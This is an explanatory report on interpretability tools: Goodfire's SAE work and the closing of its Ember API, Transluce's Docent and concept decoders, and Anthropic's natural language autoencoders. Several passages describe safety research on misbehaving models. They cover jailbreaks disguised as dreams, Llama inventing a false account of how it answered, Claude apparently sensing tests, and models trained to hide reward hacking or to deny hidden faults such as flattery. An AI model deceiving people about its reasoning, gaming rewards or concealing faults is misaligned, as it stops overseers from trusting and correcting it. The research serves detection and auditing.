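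Rakuten deployed the SAE probes, and Goodfire called this the first known use of SAEs by a business to guard a language model. Outsiders cannot repeat the most important test because the messages are private. Rakuten's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a filing on how it manages AI risks, confirms in general terms that the company uses guardrails to remove personal data from the inputs and outputs of generative models.

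### A model that only speaks DNA

Most of Goodfire's other well-known projects involved scientific models. Prompting usually works better than steering for an ordinary chatbot, but a model trained on DNA can't follow written instructions. A biologist can give it the start of a gene to continue, but can't ask in words for a protein with a particular shape. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* makes this argument about a model that "only speaks nucleotide", the four-letter alphabet of DNA.

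Scientific models may also have learned things that no biologist knows, and nobody can prompt for a concept that has no name yet. Peng and colleagues had recommended SAEs for finding such unknown concepts.

Evo 2 was the first big test of the tools. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, released it in February 2025 in versions with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters. The institute trained it on 9 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life. Goodfire trained an SAE on layer 26 of the 32 layers in the smaller version. This was later than in its Llama SAEs, and the company suspected the reason was Evo 2's tiny vocabulary, because once the model has interpreted a sequence, it needs few further layers to choose between four letters.

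The features matched many things biologists already knew about. Some were active on the parts of DNA that code for proteins, and others on stretches that produce particular shapes in the protein, such as helices. One was active on prophages, which are viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome. Goodfire systematically checked many of these matches against existing genome annotations. This is good evidence that the features are meaningful, but a comparison with existing annotations can't show whether any of them represents something new.

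*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* appeared in *Nature* in March 2026, with several Goodfire researchers among its authors. The SAE, *Evo 2 Layer 26 Mixed*, is free to download, so outsiders could also test it.

*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the prophage feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes the feature was active almost only on the prophages, and in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is chance, the feature scored 0.636, a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and geNomad, an existing tool for finding viruses, scored about 0.79. The feature came close to the classifier, which is impressive for a single feature that nobody had trained to find prophages, but someone who just wants to find prophages would do better with geNomad.

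Other groups have taken up the approach. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SAE features of Evo 2 were easier to interpret than its raw activations in 42 of 55 tests, especially in intermediate layers. *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* describes training new SAEs to help separate real from false reports of large genetic changes. The researchers trained them on layer 26, which they noted Goodfire had used.

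Steering progressed less. In 2025, Goodfire reported "early signs of life" in steering Evo 2 to design proteins, and said it was considerably harder than steering a language model. A year later, Arc Institute's *Evo 2* described the laboratory successes so far, in which researchers had directed the model by means other than steering. In one experiment, they designed 285 viruses that attack bacteria, 16 of which worked, after fine-tuning Evo 2 on thousands of related viruses. In another, they used other models' predictions to guide Evo 2's output, which let them control which parts of a DNA sequence are accessible in mouse cells.

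### Genetic variants and the Mayo Clinic

In September 2025, Goodfire announced a collaboration with the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital and research group, to study what genomic models have learned. The announcement described aims but no results, and included a disclosure that the Mayo Clinic had a financial interest in the technology. Goodfire published results in 2026 in *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions*.

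Doctors often find a genetic variant in a patient and don't know whether it causes disease. About 2 million of the roughly 4.2 million variants in ClinVar, a public database, are "of uncertain significance". Goodfire and the Mayo Clinic trained a probe on Evo 2's activations to predict which variants are harmful. The probe compares the activations for the normal sequence with those for the variant.

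The probe summarises many positions in the sequence, and averaging them loses information. Suppose two sequences each have two features and two positions. In the first, a different feature is active at each position, giving (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the second, both features are active at the first position and neither at the second, giving (1, 1) and (0, 0). The average is (0.5, 0.5) for both sequences, but the covariance, which measures whether features occur together, is −0.25 for the first and 0.25 for the second. The probe uses covariances, so it can detect that a motif lies inside a particular structure.

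The probe reached an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 ClinVar variants that change a single letter, and 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, which it had not seen in training. But ClinVar's classified variants tend to be well studied, so the probe may do worse on uncertain variants, where doctors most need help.

To explain its predictions, the team trained more probes for known biological properties and measured how much each variant changed their outputs. A language model then turned these changes into a written explanation. Another model rated the explanations for 154 variants on a scale up to 5. The average was 3.8, compared with 2.8 for explanations based only on general information about the variant. The predictions for all 4.2 million variants are free to look up online. The paper was under peer review.

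Goodfire acknowledges that the probes can detect only mechanisms that biologists have already described, and it suggests SAEs as a way to find others. The project shows that there is demand for looking inside scientific models, but the Mayo Clinic's results came from probes, not from a dictionary of features.

### Prima Mente's search for signs of Alzheimer's

The project with Prima Mente, an AI neuroscience company, came closer to discovery. Prima Mente had trained Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model, on DNA and its methylation, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. A classifier built on Pleiades could use loose DNA fragments in a blood sample to predict whether the person had Alzheimer's disease. Prima Mente didn't know which signals the classifier used, and had thousands of candidates to choose from for expensive laboratory work.

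Goodfire researchers joined Prima Mente's team and built the analysis there, according to Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection*. Prima Mente was therefore buying expert labour as much as software, and there is no obvious way to price such work per token.

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that probes found accurate information about both a fragment's methylation and its length in the last layer of Pleiades. The probes didn't show which of the two the classifier relied on, so Goodfire trained an SAE on the same layer and used attribution to trace the predictions back to features. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. The team had expected the classifier to rely on methylation, which earlier research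 had linked to the disease.

They then tested fragment length without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful across random samples of the training data. They used these 11 to train a simple statistical model to predict Alzheimer's, with data from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease, and tested it on 25 people from a separate study.

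| Measures used | AUROC on 25 new people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three together | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

With 25 people, the intervals are very wide. Those for fragment length and methylation overlap heavily, so the data don't firmly establish that length is the better predictor. Goodfire itself notes that length could have been related to how the samples were collected and not to the disease. The full model did no better than chance on Parkinson's disease, which suggests that it isn't detecting brain disease in general. Tests on more people were still under way.

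Cancer researchers already use fragment length as a measurement. Someone could have tested it for Alzheimer's without examining a model's internals, but Goodfire knew of no systematic attempt. The SAE moved this known measurement to the top of a long list of possible hypotheses. Goodfire fairly calls this "hypothesis triage", a more modest achievement than discovering new biology. It could still be worth a lot to a company deciding which experiments to pay for.

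### Better candidates for Radical AI

Radical AI uses AI models and robotic laboratories to develop new materials. Goodfire's *Partnering with Radical AI to Advance Materials Science with Interpretability* announced their collaboration in July 2025 but gave no results. In 2026, Goodfire's *Using Self-Correcting Search to Accelerate Materials Discovery* reported that the collaboration had produced about 30% more viable candidate materials.

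The project used MatterGen, a model that generates crystal structures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. It aimed to find materials with a band gap between 4 and 6 electronvolts, a property that matters for semiconductors. Existing methods can steer MatterGen towards this target, but if they steer too strongly, it keeps producing the same few materials.

Goodfire trained a probe to predict the band gap of the finished material from the model's activations partway through generation. After each step, the system accepts the step if the predicted band gap has moved closer to the target. Otherwise, it accepts the step only some of the time, and less often the worse the prediction is. Accepting a few bad steps helps the search avoid getting stuck. The model can now recover from a mistake it would otherwise have carried through to the end.

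A candidate counted as viable if it was likely to be stable, differed from the others in the batch and was not already known. About 10% of the candidates from the fine-tuned MatterGen had passed all the filters, so a 30% improvement raises the share to roughly 13%. The method beat the existing one at every strength of guidance that Goodfire tried.

Goodfire did not report that anyone had made the materials, and the stability and band gap figures were computed estimates. The method did not need an SAE because the target was a known property that a program could calculate, which made it easy to label examples for a probe.

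## Transluce after Monitor, 2025 to 2026

In March 2025 Transluce, the nonprofit that had built Monitor, released Docent, a tool that analyses the transcripts of AI agents. These agents are language models that work through long tasks by running commands, editing files or using other tools. Docent needs only text, unlike Goodfire's projects, which needed models whose activations the company could record.

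### Docent and the reading of transcripts

An agent's transcript records what it wrote, which tools it called and what they returned. A single transcript can be up to hundreds of thousands of tokens long, according to Transluce's launch note, *Analyzing long agent transcripts Docent*, and a benchmark can produce hundreds of transcripts. In *Introducing Docent*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) promised that users could find, within minutes, broken tasks, unexpected behaviour and faults in the software around an agent.

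Docent uses other language models to read the transcripts and does not examine activations. It can therefore work on closed models, which Monitor could not do, but it can only find what shows up in an agent's words and actions. If a model's activations encode a suspicion that it is being tested and the transcript shows no sign of this, Docent cannot detect it.

Users upload a collection of runs, with data such as scores and model names, and ask a question in plain language. Transluce's *Docent Agent* describes the result as a report that cites the runs behind each claim. Users can also refine a vague worry such as "cheating" into a detailed rubric and have a language model apply it to every run to see how common the behaviour is.

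The analysing model might parse the data wrongly or pick examples that support its conclusion, and these mistakes would not show in the finished report. Transluce addresses this in *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) by having the model write its analysis as a series of steps that a person can inspect in a web page. Some steps are database queries, which give the same answer every time. Others ask a language model to judge the text, and a careful user would spot-check these.

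Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) examines why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, which tests how well agents carry out tasks on a command line. When Transluce reran the benchmark, the gap was 11.4 points. Using Docent, Transluce found a probable cause in under an hour. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs, compared with 29% for the older one, and the instructions did not mention a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer model led by 7 points.

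That last comparison is suggestive, but it leaves out the long tasks on which the newer model struggled. Rerunning those tasks with a longer limit would show whether the time limit was the problem. Even so, knowing that it was the likely problem helps a developer who might otherwise conclude that the newer model was worse. This finding didn't require looking inside either model.

Transluce reports that users have also applied Docent to long reasoning traces and to monitoring models during reinforcement learning. In 2026 Docent was in public alpha, an early release open to anyone. Transluce received no revenue from the big AI developers as organisations in 2025, from Docent or otherwise.

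By November 2026, Transluce had stopped promoting Monitor. Docent was the only product in the menu of Transluce's website, and the site's *Research* page listed Monitor only as a post from October 2024. These pages don't show whether the old demo still runs. Monitor's code is in a public repository called observatory, and Docent's is in another called docent.

### Training a model to answer questions about activations

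Transluce kept working on activations but stopped having people browse them. Monitor had relied on general-purpose language models to make sense of lists of neurons. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) argue that such tools can be no better than those models, which were not trained for interpretability. They propose training a model specifically to interpret other models, since anyone can check its predictions about another model's behaviour against what that model does.

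They built on LatentQA, a method that Pan, Chen and Transluce's Steinhardt introduced in 2024. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a commercial language model first writes prompts that give the target model some known property, such as a goal or a persona, along with questions and answers about that property. The researchers record the target model's activations as it processes each prompt. They then insert the activations into a second model, the decoder, in place of word vectors, add a question, and train the decoder to produce the answer.

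In one training example, a user tells the target model to include a paradox about quantum mechanics in its next reply. The decoder learns to answer a question about how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer mentions paradoxes and quantum mechanics. The hope is that a decoder trained on many such examples will also answer correctly when nobody knows the answer.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) criticizes earlier work for training and testing such decoders only on narrow tasks, and trains them on a wider variety. The original, LatentQA, has also been difficult to reproduce. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) leaves it out as a baseline because the researchers could not get it to work from the published code and model, and a broken baseline would have made their own method look better by comparison.

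### How a Predictive Concept Decoder works

A LatentQA decoder reads the full activations, so nobody can see which part of them led to an answer. Huang and colleagues put a bottleneck in the way. An encoder first reduces each activation vector $a$ to a short list of concepts:

$$a' = W_{emb}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc}).$$

$W_{enc}$ scores the activation against 32,768 learned directions, which the paper calls concepts. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and $W_{emb}$ turns those 16 back into a vector. The decoder receives this vector and a question, but not the original activations. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't tailor the concepts to the answer and has to select ones that would be useful for many questions.

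The target model was Llama 3.1 8B, and the encoder read its activations at layer 15. The decoder was a copy of Llama with a small set of added weights. To train both parts without labelled data, the team cut web text into passages of 48 tokens. Llama read the first 32 tokens, the encoder compressed its activations on tokens 17 to 32 into concepts, and the decoder predicted the last 16 tokens from those concepts. It could do this well only if the concepts carried information about the text that followed.

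Over a run of 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts stopped appearing in any top 16. Adding a loss term that pushed inactive concepts towards the activations they nearly matched kept more than 90% active. The team then froze the encoder and trained the decoder on questions about what Llama had assumed about a user, such as marital status. The decoder did about as well as LatentQA on gender and age, which were held back for testing, despite the bottleneck.

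The concepts were also labelled automatically, with the method Transluce had used for neurons. When Llama received a question about hormones from a user it inferred was male, the relevant concepts included some labelled with the names "Jeff" and "Luis". A person can guess why these might encode maleness, but would be unlikely to search for them.

### Jailbreaks, secret hints and injected thoughts

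In the first case study, Huang and colleagues disguised 50 dangerous requests in three ways that got past Llama's refusals. They gave the decoder activations from the prompt alone and asked what the assistant was thinking about. When the requests were disguised as dreams, the decoder recognised the harmful action 50% of the time, while LatentQA and asking Llama directly each succeeded less than 30% of the time. On another disguise, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success rate.

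The second study tested Llama on prime numbers such as the 9,973rd, which it could give correctly only when the prompt included the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to make up a clever mathematical trick. The decoders usually revealed the hint. Without the bottleneck, the new decoder did best and LatentQA was a close second. With 16 concepts, the new decoder achieved a nontrivial score only after the full 72 million tokens of training.

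Both tests have the same weakness. The harmful request and the hint were in text Llama had just read, so a decoder could succeed by recovering that text from the activations. That would still be useful when a model gives a false account of itself. But another language model might do just as well by reading the hint prompt, and would be much simpler to run.

The third study avoids this problem. The team added a vector for one of 58 concepts, such as oceans or denim, to Llama's activations while it read the message "Hi." The text gave no clue to the concept, but the decoder named a directly relevant one far more often than LatentQA or Llama itself did. However, when the team compared the dictionaries alone, an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) found more directly relevant features than the new encoder. The team concluded that SAEs might still be the best dictionaries for studying activations.

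The bottleneck is meant to let a person check a surprising answer against the concepts behind it. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety. When asked whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentions legal contexts. But the same label also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept may well be active on all sorts of text. Measuring how often it is active on harmless requests would be a better test.

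The team also re-examined an error previously studied with Monitor, in which Llama gets comparisons such as 9.11 and 9.9 wrong. The decoder's output mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. These results fit the earlier explanation, but the evidence would be stronger if the concepts were less active on comparisons that Llama gets right.

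Transluce put the trained decoder online so that anyone could ask it questions. Transluce has since made this line of work one of its main programmes, called "Oversight Foundation Models". In August 2026, it published work on scaling activation oracles to models with a trillion parameters.

### Natural language autoencoders on Neuronpedia

Anthropic took a different route to the same goal. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a pair of models that translate activations into English and back. One model, the verbalizer, receives a single activation vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, measured as the fraction of variance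 explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}.$$

Here $h$ is the real activation, $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. The score is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Nobody has to supply questions or correct answers, which removes LatentQA's main limitation. But the reward doesn't require the English to be true or even readable. The team first trained both models on summaries in which Claude imagined what a language model might be thinking as it read a text. Without this step, some runs produced gibberish that the reconstructor could still decode.

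Anthropic released its code and several trained natural language autoencoders. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) hosts them for a 70-billion-parameter Llama and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma. A visitor chats with the model or loads a prepared scenario, such as one about deception, then picks a token and reads its explanation. The tool has no searchable feature labels or sliders. Neuronpedia warns on the page that explanations can be wrong.

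The method requires a lot of compute. Training the Gemma NLA from an FVE of 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. Each explanation is about 500 tokens long, so explaining every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens, and Docent's users have transcripts many times that length.

### Telling a faithful explanation from a plausible one

NLA explanations often contain false claims about the input text. Given a passage on Korean historical records, one NLA produced an explanation naming a source that the passage never mentioned. Users can catch such errors by checking the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than names and quotations, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also tends to worsen the reconstruction more than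 deleting a false one, but this pattern is too inconsistent to show whether any single claim is true.

These rules come from claims about the text, which anyone can check. It is uncertain whether they also hold for claims about what the model is thinking, which are the claims people want an NLA for. Evidence for those claims has to come from elsewhere.

One option is to edit the explanation and steer the model with the change. Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended a couplet about a carrot with "rabbit", and the explanation at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbits to mice in the explanation, had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors, and steered Claude with the difference. Claude then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Another option is to look for evidence outside the model, such as in its training data. When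 an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, its explanations kept mentioning Russian well before the reply. The team traced this to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

A user can also check the claim on cases where it should be false. Among 50 ordinary coding transcripts, only two had explanations suggesting that Claude thought it was being tested, and both transcripts were about designing tests. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 real evaluations, including seven in which Claude never mentioned a test.

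The possibility that the verbalizer is guessing is the hardest to rule out. In one experiment, AI agents investigated a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit known flaws in its own reward system and to hide this. Agents with an NLA could find the cause without seeing the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the misbehaving model, so it already contained information about the hidden behavior and could have been guessing from that. This may not matter to an auditor, but it should matter to anyone who wants to know what the model was representing at a particular token.

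In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language from either the text or NLA explanations of its own activations. Qwen did better with the explanations for almost every wording of the question, so they contained information that it had picked up but could not report. However, Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen did with either. They also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and similar methods were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. For many questions, then, it makes sense to show the transcript to a stronger model first.

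More training does not reliably reduce false claims. Bazzani and Mossing found that every test score rose in the first 100 steps, but some later fell while reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding true claims briefly at the end of training made explanations more accurate, but doing so throughout made them vague.

Predictive Concept Decoders and NLAs fail in somewhat different ways. A decoder can guess its answer from the question, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording questions changed the scores of their own question-answering models by up to 10%. An NLA isn't asked a question, so its unprompted mention of Russian is stronger evidence than a decoder's "yes" to a question about Russian. But nobody can trace an NLA's sentence to a part of the activation, while a decoder's list of concepts at least makes that possible.

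### Who pays for Transluce

Transluce can afford to offer tools that earn little because it is funded largely by donations. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on 3 November 2026, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. All of these gifts came without conditions on their use.

The policy bars funding that would give a donor editorial control or put a subject off limits. Transluce holds no shares in AI developers, and staff with a significant financial interest in one may not evaluate its systems. It may charge developers for evaluations or products but must disclose when an evaluation is paid, and by November 2026 it had done no paid ones. (Its pilot at OpenAI, due to start in early December, is also unpaid.)

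The disclosed 38% counts only gifts from people who worked for a developer when they gave. It excludes gifts from former employees and grants from charities whose money came from AI investments. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects to these indirect ties. He argues that investors in AI companies fund the charities that fund the evaluators, and that staff move freely among all three. He cites, for example, a board member of METR, another evaluator, who had been a founding adviser to Transluce. He asks how the public would feel if oil companies and their investors had the same ties to environmental inspectors.

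Bak-Coleman's argument concerns whether outsiders have reason to trust the arrangement. It doesn't depend on Transluce having softened a finding, and he doesn't point to a case where it did. Open tools address part of this concern. The founders planned in 2024 to test their methods publicly on open models before working with the big labs, and anyone who doubts a result from Docent can inspect the transcripts and repeat the analysis. Outsiders can't do this with the unreleased models and private records that an evaluator sees inside a lab.

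## The closing of Ember in February 2026 and what stayed open

In February 2026, Goodfire added a line to its web page about the 70B model: "Our SAE demo interface and API have been deprecated." The same line also appeared on the page for McGrath's write-up of the 2024 preview. Goodfire gave no reason, exact date or instructions for developers whose programs relied on Ember. Companies often keep deprecated software running for a while, so it's unclear from the notice when the service stopped or how much warning customers had.

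Goodfire's blog posts that month were about other topics. Two from 5 February covered a new funding round and the company's plans for intentionally designing AI models, and one from 25 February covered recording the activations of a trillion-parameter model.

Goodfire was already playing down the public API in April 2025, four months after the launch. That month it added a note to the original announcement saying that Ember had grown into a general-purpose platform, and described the service for the two Llama models as "an early application" and a "demo use case". The wording suggested that the API might not be central to the company's plans, although Contrary Research was still calling Ember the flagship product that August.

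API Evangelist's *Goodfire*, a profile from October 2026, still lists Ember as the company's only API eight months after it closed, though it notes that Goodfire is moving its interpretability work to a newer platform, Silico. Third-party software for Ember also remained available. Socket's *ember-inspect* describes a free library for running standard tests on Ember's models. Anyone can still install the library, but it has little use without the service, since its example code first checks for a Goodfire API key.

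### What Goodfire had given away

The SAEs remained available after Ember closed because Goodfire had published them on 10 January 2025, less than three weeks after Ember's launch. Goodfire said in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* that it released them to speed up interpretability research. On a typical token, 91 features are active in the 8B model's SAE and 121 in the 70B model's. Users of the 70B model's SAE must accept Meta's Llama 3.3 licence.

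The download page, Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*, lists one large file of 4.3 GB, a short configuration file and a readme. The size of the large file is enough to work out what is in it. The SAE has 65,536 features, and the model's residual stream has 8,192 dimensions. The encoder and the decoder each need one number for every pairing of a feature with a dimension, and each number takes four bytes:

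$$2 \times 65{,}536 \times 8{,}192 \times 4\ \text{bytes} \approx 4.3\ \text{GB}.$$

The file therefore contains only weights, not feature labels. On the model card, Goodfire told people who wanted the labels to get them through Ember.

Goodfire seems more likely to have left out the labels for commercial reasons than for safety. The SAE's numbered directions are hard to use without labels, so people who downloaded it had a reason to open an Ember account. Goodfire may have had safety in mind, but it had already removed the features it considered toxic and could have removed their labels too and released the rest. Size can't have been the reason, because 65,536 labels of 50 characters each would take up about 3 MB, less than a thousandth of what the weights take up.

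That reason no longer applied once the API closed, but Goodfire did not release the labels. In September 2026, its page on Hugging Face, where it publishes its models, had two datasets, and neither contained labels for Llama.

Some outsiders seem to have a copy of the labels. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) reused 61,521 existing labels for the 70B SAE, apparently Goodfire's own. They suggest that the other 4,015 were missing because Goodfire had removed harmful features. This can explain only part of the gap, because Goodfire said it removed about 3.5% of the dictionary, or roughly 2,300 features, including dead ones.

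The removed features are not in the download either. Goodfire invited safety researchers to request them by email, as it had with the API. The released dictionary still has 65,536 slots, exactly eight times the width of the residual stream, so Goodfire probably blanked the removed features and kept their slots. Auto Steer wasn't part of the release and appears on neither the download page nor the company's list of public models and datasets, although Goodfire had promised in December 2024 to publish a research post on its steering improvements in the new year.

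### New labels on Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia had begun hosting the 70B SAE three months before Ember closed. In its November 2025 newsletter, *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, Neuronpedia said it did so "by popular demand" and that this was the largest model it had supported. Users could look up features, search the labels and find the features most active on their own text. Neuronpedia added steering on 22 November. Its batch service accepted up to four prompts at a time, each up to 256 tokens long. Ember had accepted texts of up to 2,048 tokens, so users moving a long-document analysis to the batch service would have to split each text into up to eight pieces.

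The download didn't include Goodfire's labels, so Neuronpedia made its own. It took 10,000 prompts of 128 tokens each (1.28 million tokens in total) from the same chat collection that Goodfire had used for training, ran them through Llama, and had a small Gemini model describe the features. A feature active on one token in a thousand would appear more than a thousand times in this sample, but one active on one token in a million would appear about once, leaving the labelling model with almost no examples.

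The labels vary a good deal in quality. Neuronpedia labels feature 34001 "release of versions and dates", which fits the tokens that the feature promotes, such as ".Release", "_notes" and "date". Its label for feature 45033, "Burberry, Gebiss, ebikes, arbres", lists a fashion brand, the German word for a set of teeth, electric bicycles and the French word for trees. Feature 978 had no label, only a button for generating one. Three features are far too few to judge the whole set, but anyone who searches these labels for a concept should expect to miss some features.

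A better set of labels would not cost much to make. At the rate EleutherAI estimated for labelling GPT-2's features, 65,536 labels would cost about $60 with an open model or $370 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plus the cost of running text through the 70B model. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) describes labelling the features of a newly trained SAE. The team recorded the passages that most activated each feature in 20 million tokens of text, then had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an inexpensive model, write every label.

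Accurate feature labels are harder to obtain. *SAEExplainer* (2026) argues that the main difficulty has moved from finding features to describing them correctly. In one of its examples, a fluent label about naval ships and their specifications scored zero on a test of accuracy. Goodfire's original labels had problems too. Before comparing the outputs of different models, Jiang and colleagues relabelled 200 features to reduce the effect of bad labels. When they relabelled the whole dictionary, their searches improved on texts similar to those used for labelling.

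Even better labels can therefore make an old study harder to repeat, because a search for "deception" may now return different features. Open platforms have this problem too. In November 2025, Neuronpedia replaced many of its labels for Gemma Scope, the free SAEs that Google DeepMind had published for its Gemma 2 models. *AxBench* had taken its test concepts from Neuronpedia's labels, so a team that rebuilt the benchmark from the current labels might get different concepts. But Neuronpedia lets anyone download its labels in bulk, so researchers can save the version they used, whereas Ember's users had to save any labels they needed before it closed in February 2026.

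### Repeating an Ember experiment

Neuronpedia still hosted the 70B SAE in November 2026. Someone who wants to repeat a study done with Ember can replace most of the service with the website and the download.

| Part of Ember | Nearest replacement |
|---|---|
| SAE weights | The same files, free to download |
| Feature labels and label search | Neuronpedia's labels for the 70B SAE |
| Reading activations | Neuronpedia, or a rented machine |
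| Steering | Neuronpedia, or a rented machine |
| Contrastive search | A home-made comparison of average activations |
| Conditions that trigger an edit | The researcher's own code |
| Auto Steer | None released |
| Removed features | A request to Goodfire |

How much these substitutions matter depends on the study. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, for example, used both the API and the download. The researchers steered Llama towards an irrelevant topic and counted how often it interrupted itself with a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and then gave a better answer. They ran the steering on their own copy of Llama, so anyone with enough hardware can repeat it.

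The team used Ember to look for the features involved in these interruptions. They collected Llama's ordinary answers to 38 prompts, then shuffled the answers so that none matched its prompt. Ember's contrastive search compared the matched pairs with the mismatched ones and returned 26 features. When the team silenced all 26, the share of answers in which Llama started again fell from 7.4% to 5.5%. Silencing random features of similar strength had no such effect.

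A researcher today can silence the same 26 features, because the paper lists them. Finding them again would be harder, because the search ran on Goodfire's servers and a home-made version would probably return a different list. The original search was also noisy, as about half of the 26 features were no more active on mismatched answers than on matched ones.

The labels affected this study too. The team preferred concrete features, such as one for Hawaiian tourism itineraries, because a model can more easily detect that it has drifted onto a concrete topic. Where labels were available, the team had a language model rate each one for concreteness and dropped the features in the lower half. The team also gave the label to the model that graded the answers. Using Neuronpedia's labels could therefore change which features were chosen and some of the grades.

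The main result still holds. When the team repeated the experiment with directions made from the titles of random Wikipedia articles, which involve no SAE, Llama recovered in 3.6% of trials, compared with 3.8% with SAE features.

The study by Berg and colleagues, in which Llama produced claims of being conscious when they turned deception features down, would be harder to repeat exactly. They chose the features by their labels, and Neuronpedia may label the same features differently, so a researcher would need the features' numbers. The strengths would also be hard to match, because Ember's unit was probably the highest activation that Goodfire had recorded for each feature, and the 4.3 GB file is too small to contain those records. If Goodfire had recorded a maximum of 10 for a feature and a researcher's own sample of text reached only 8, a setting of 0.5 would mean adding 5 in the original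 study and 4 in the repeat. That difference matters when the useful range is as narrow as it was for the pirate feature.

Researchers who work with other SAEs already deal with this. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) took the highest activations for two models from Neuronpedia's API, measured them for a third, and then tried different multiples to find the best strength. A repeat of Berg and colleagues' study could do the same and report results for a range of strengths, which would be more informative than matching the original settings.

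The download also allowed experiments that Ember had never supported. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have hidden faults, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and to deny them when asked. Ember ran only the standard model, but with the SAE's weights the team could look for features inside the altered versions.

An AI investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 used different tools to look for the fault. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The SAE helped little on any type of model, while the best tool, which had a second model write many varied texts for the model under investigation to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%. The SAE may have been at a disadvantage because Goodfire had trained it on the unaltered Llama, so it might have no feature for a behavior the model learned later. The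 result is still discouraging for anyone who hoped to audit models with an SAE, and outsiders could run the test only because Goodfire had made the SAE freely available.

### Who gains from giving features away

In return for its free SAEs, Goodfire received credit in both the resistance study and Jiang and colleagues' paper, which appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. Jiang and colleagues also produced some of the best evidence that the SAE is useful. They used it to search the training data of Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, for unexpected correlations between features of the prompts and features of the answers. In a sample of 10,000 examples, features for mathematics and lists occurred with features for hope, because many of the mathematical answers contained the words "I hope it is correct".

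The trained model had picked up the phrase and even used it in answers to some programming questions. A language model asked to look for such patterns in the same data missed this one. In a separate test, comparing the outputs of different models cost two to eight times less with the SAE than with language models alone. Peng and colleagues had recommended SAEs for this kind of open-ended search.

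Running the API, by contrast, cost money every month. The 70B model needs at least two H100 chips to run at 16 bits. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour each, two chips cost about $3,650 a month, whether or not anyone is using them. Under Ember's standard limits, one customer could spend at most about $4,100 a month on the 70B model. To cover the chips alone, Goodfire needed the equivalent of one customer using the API at that limit nearly around the clock, and researchers tend to work in short bursts. Goodfire also had to pay staff to maintain the service for two models from 2024, which customers could replace with better free ones.

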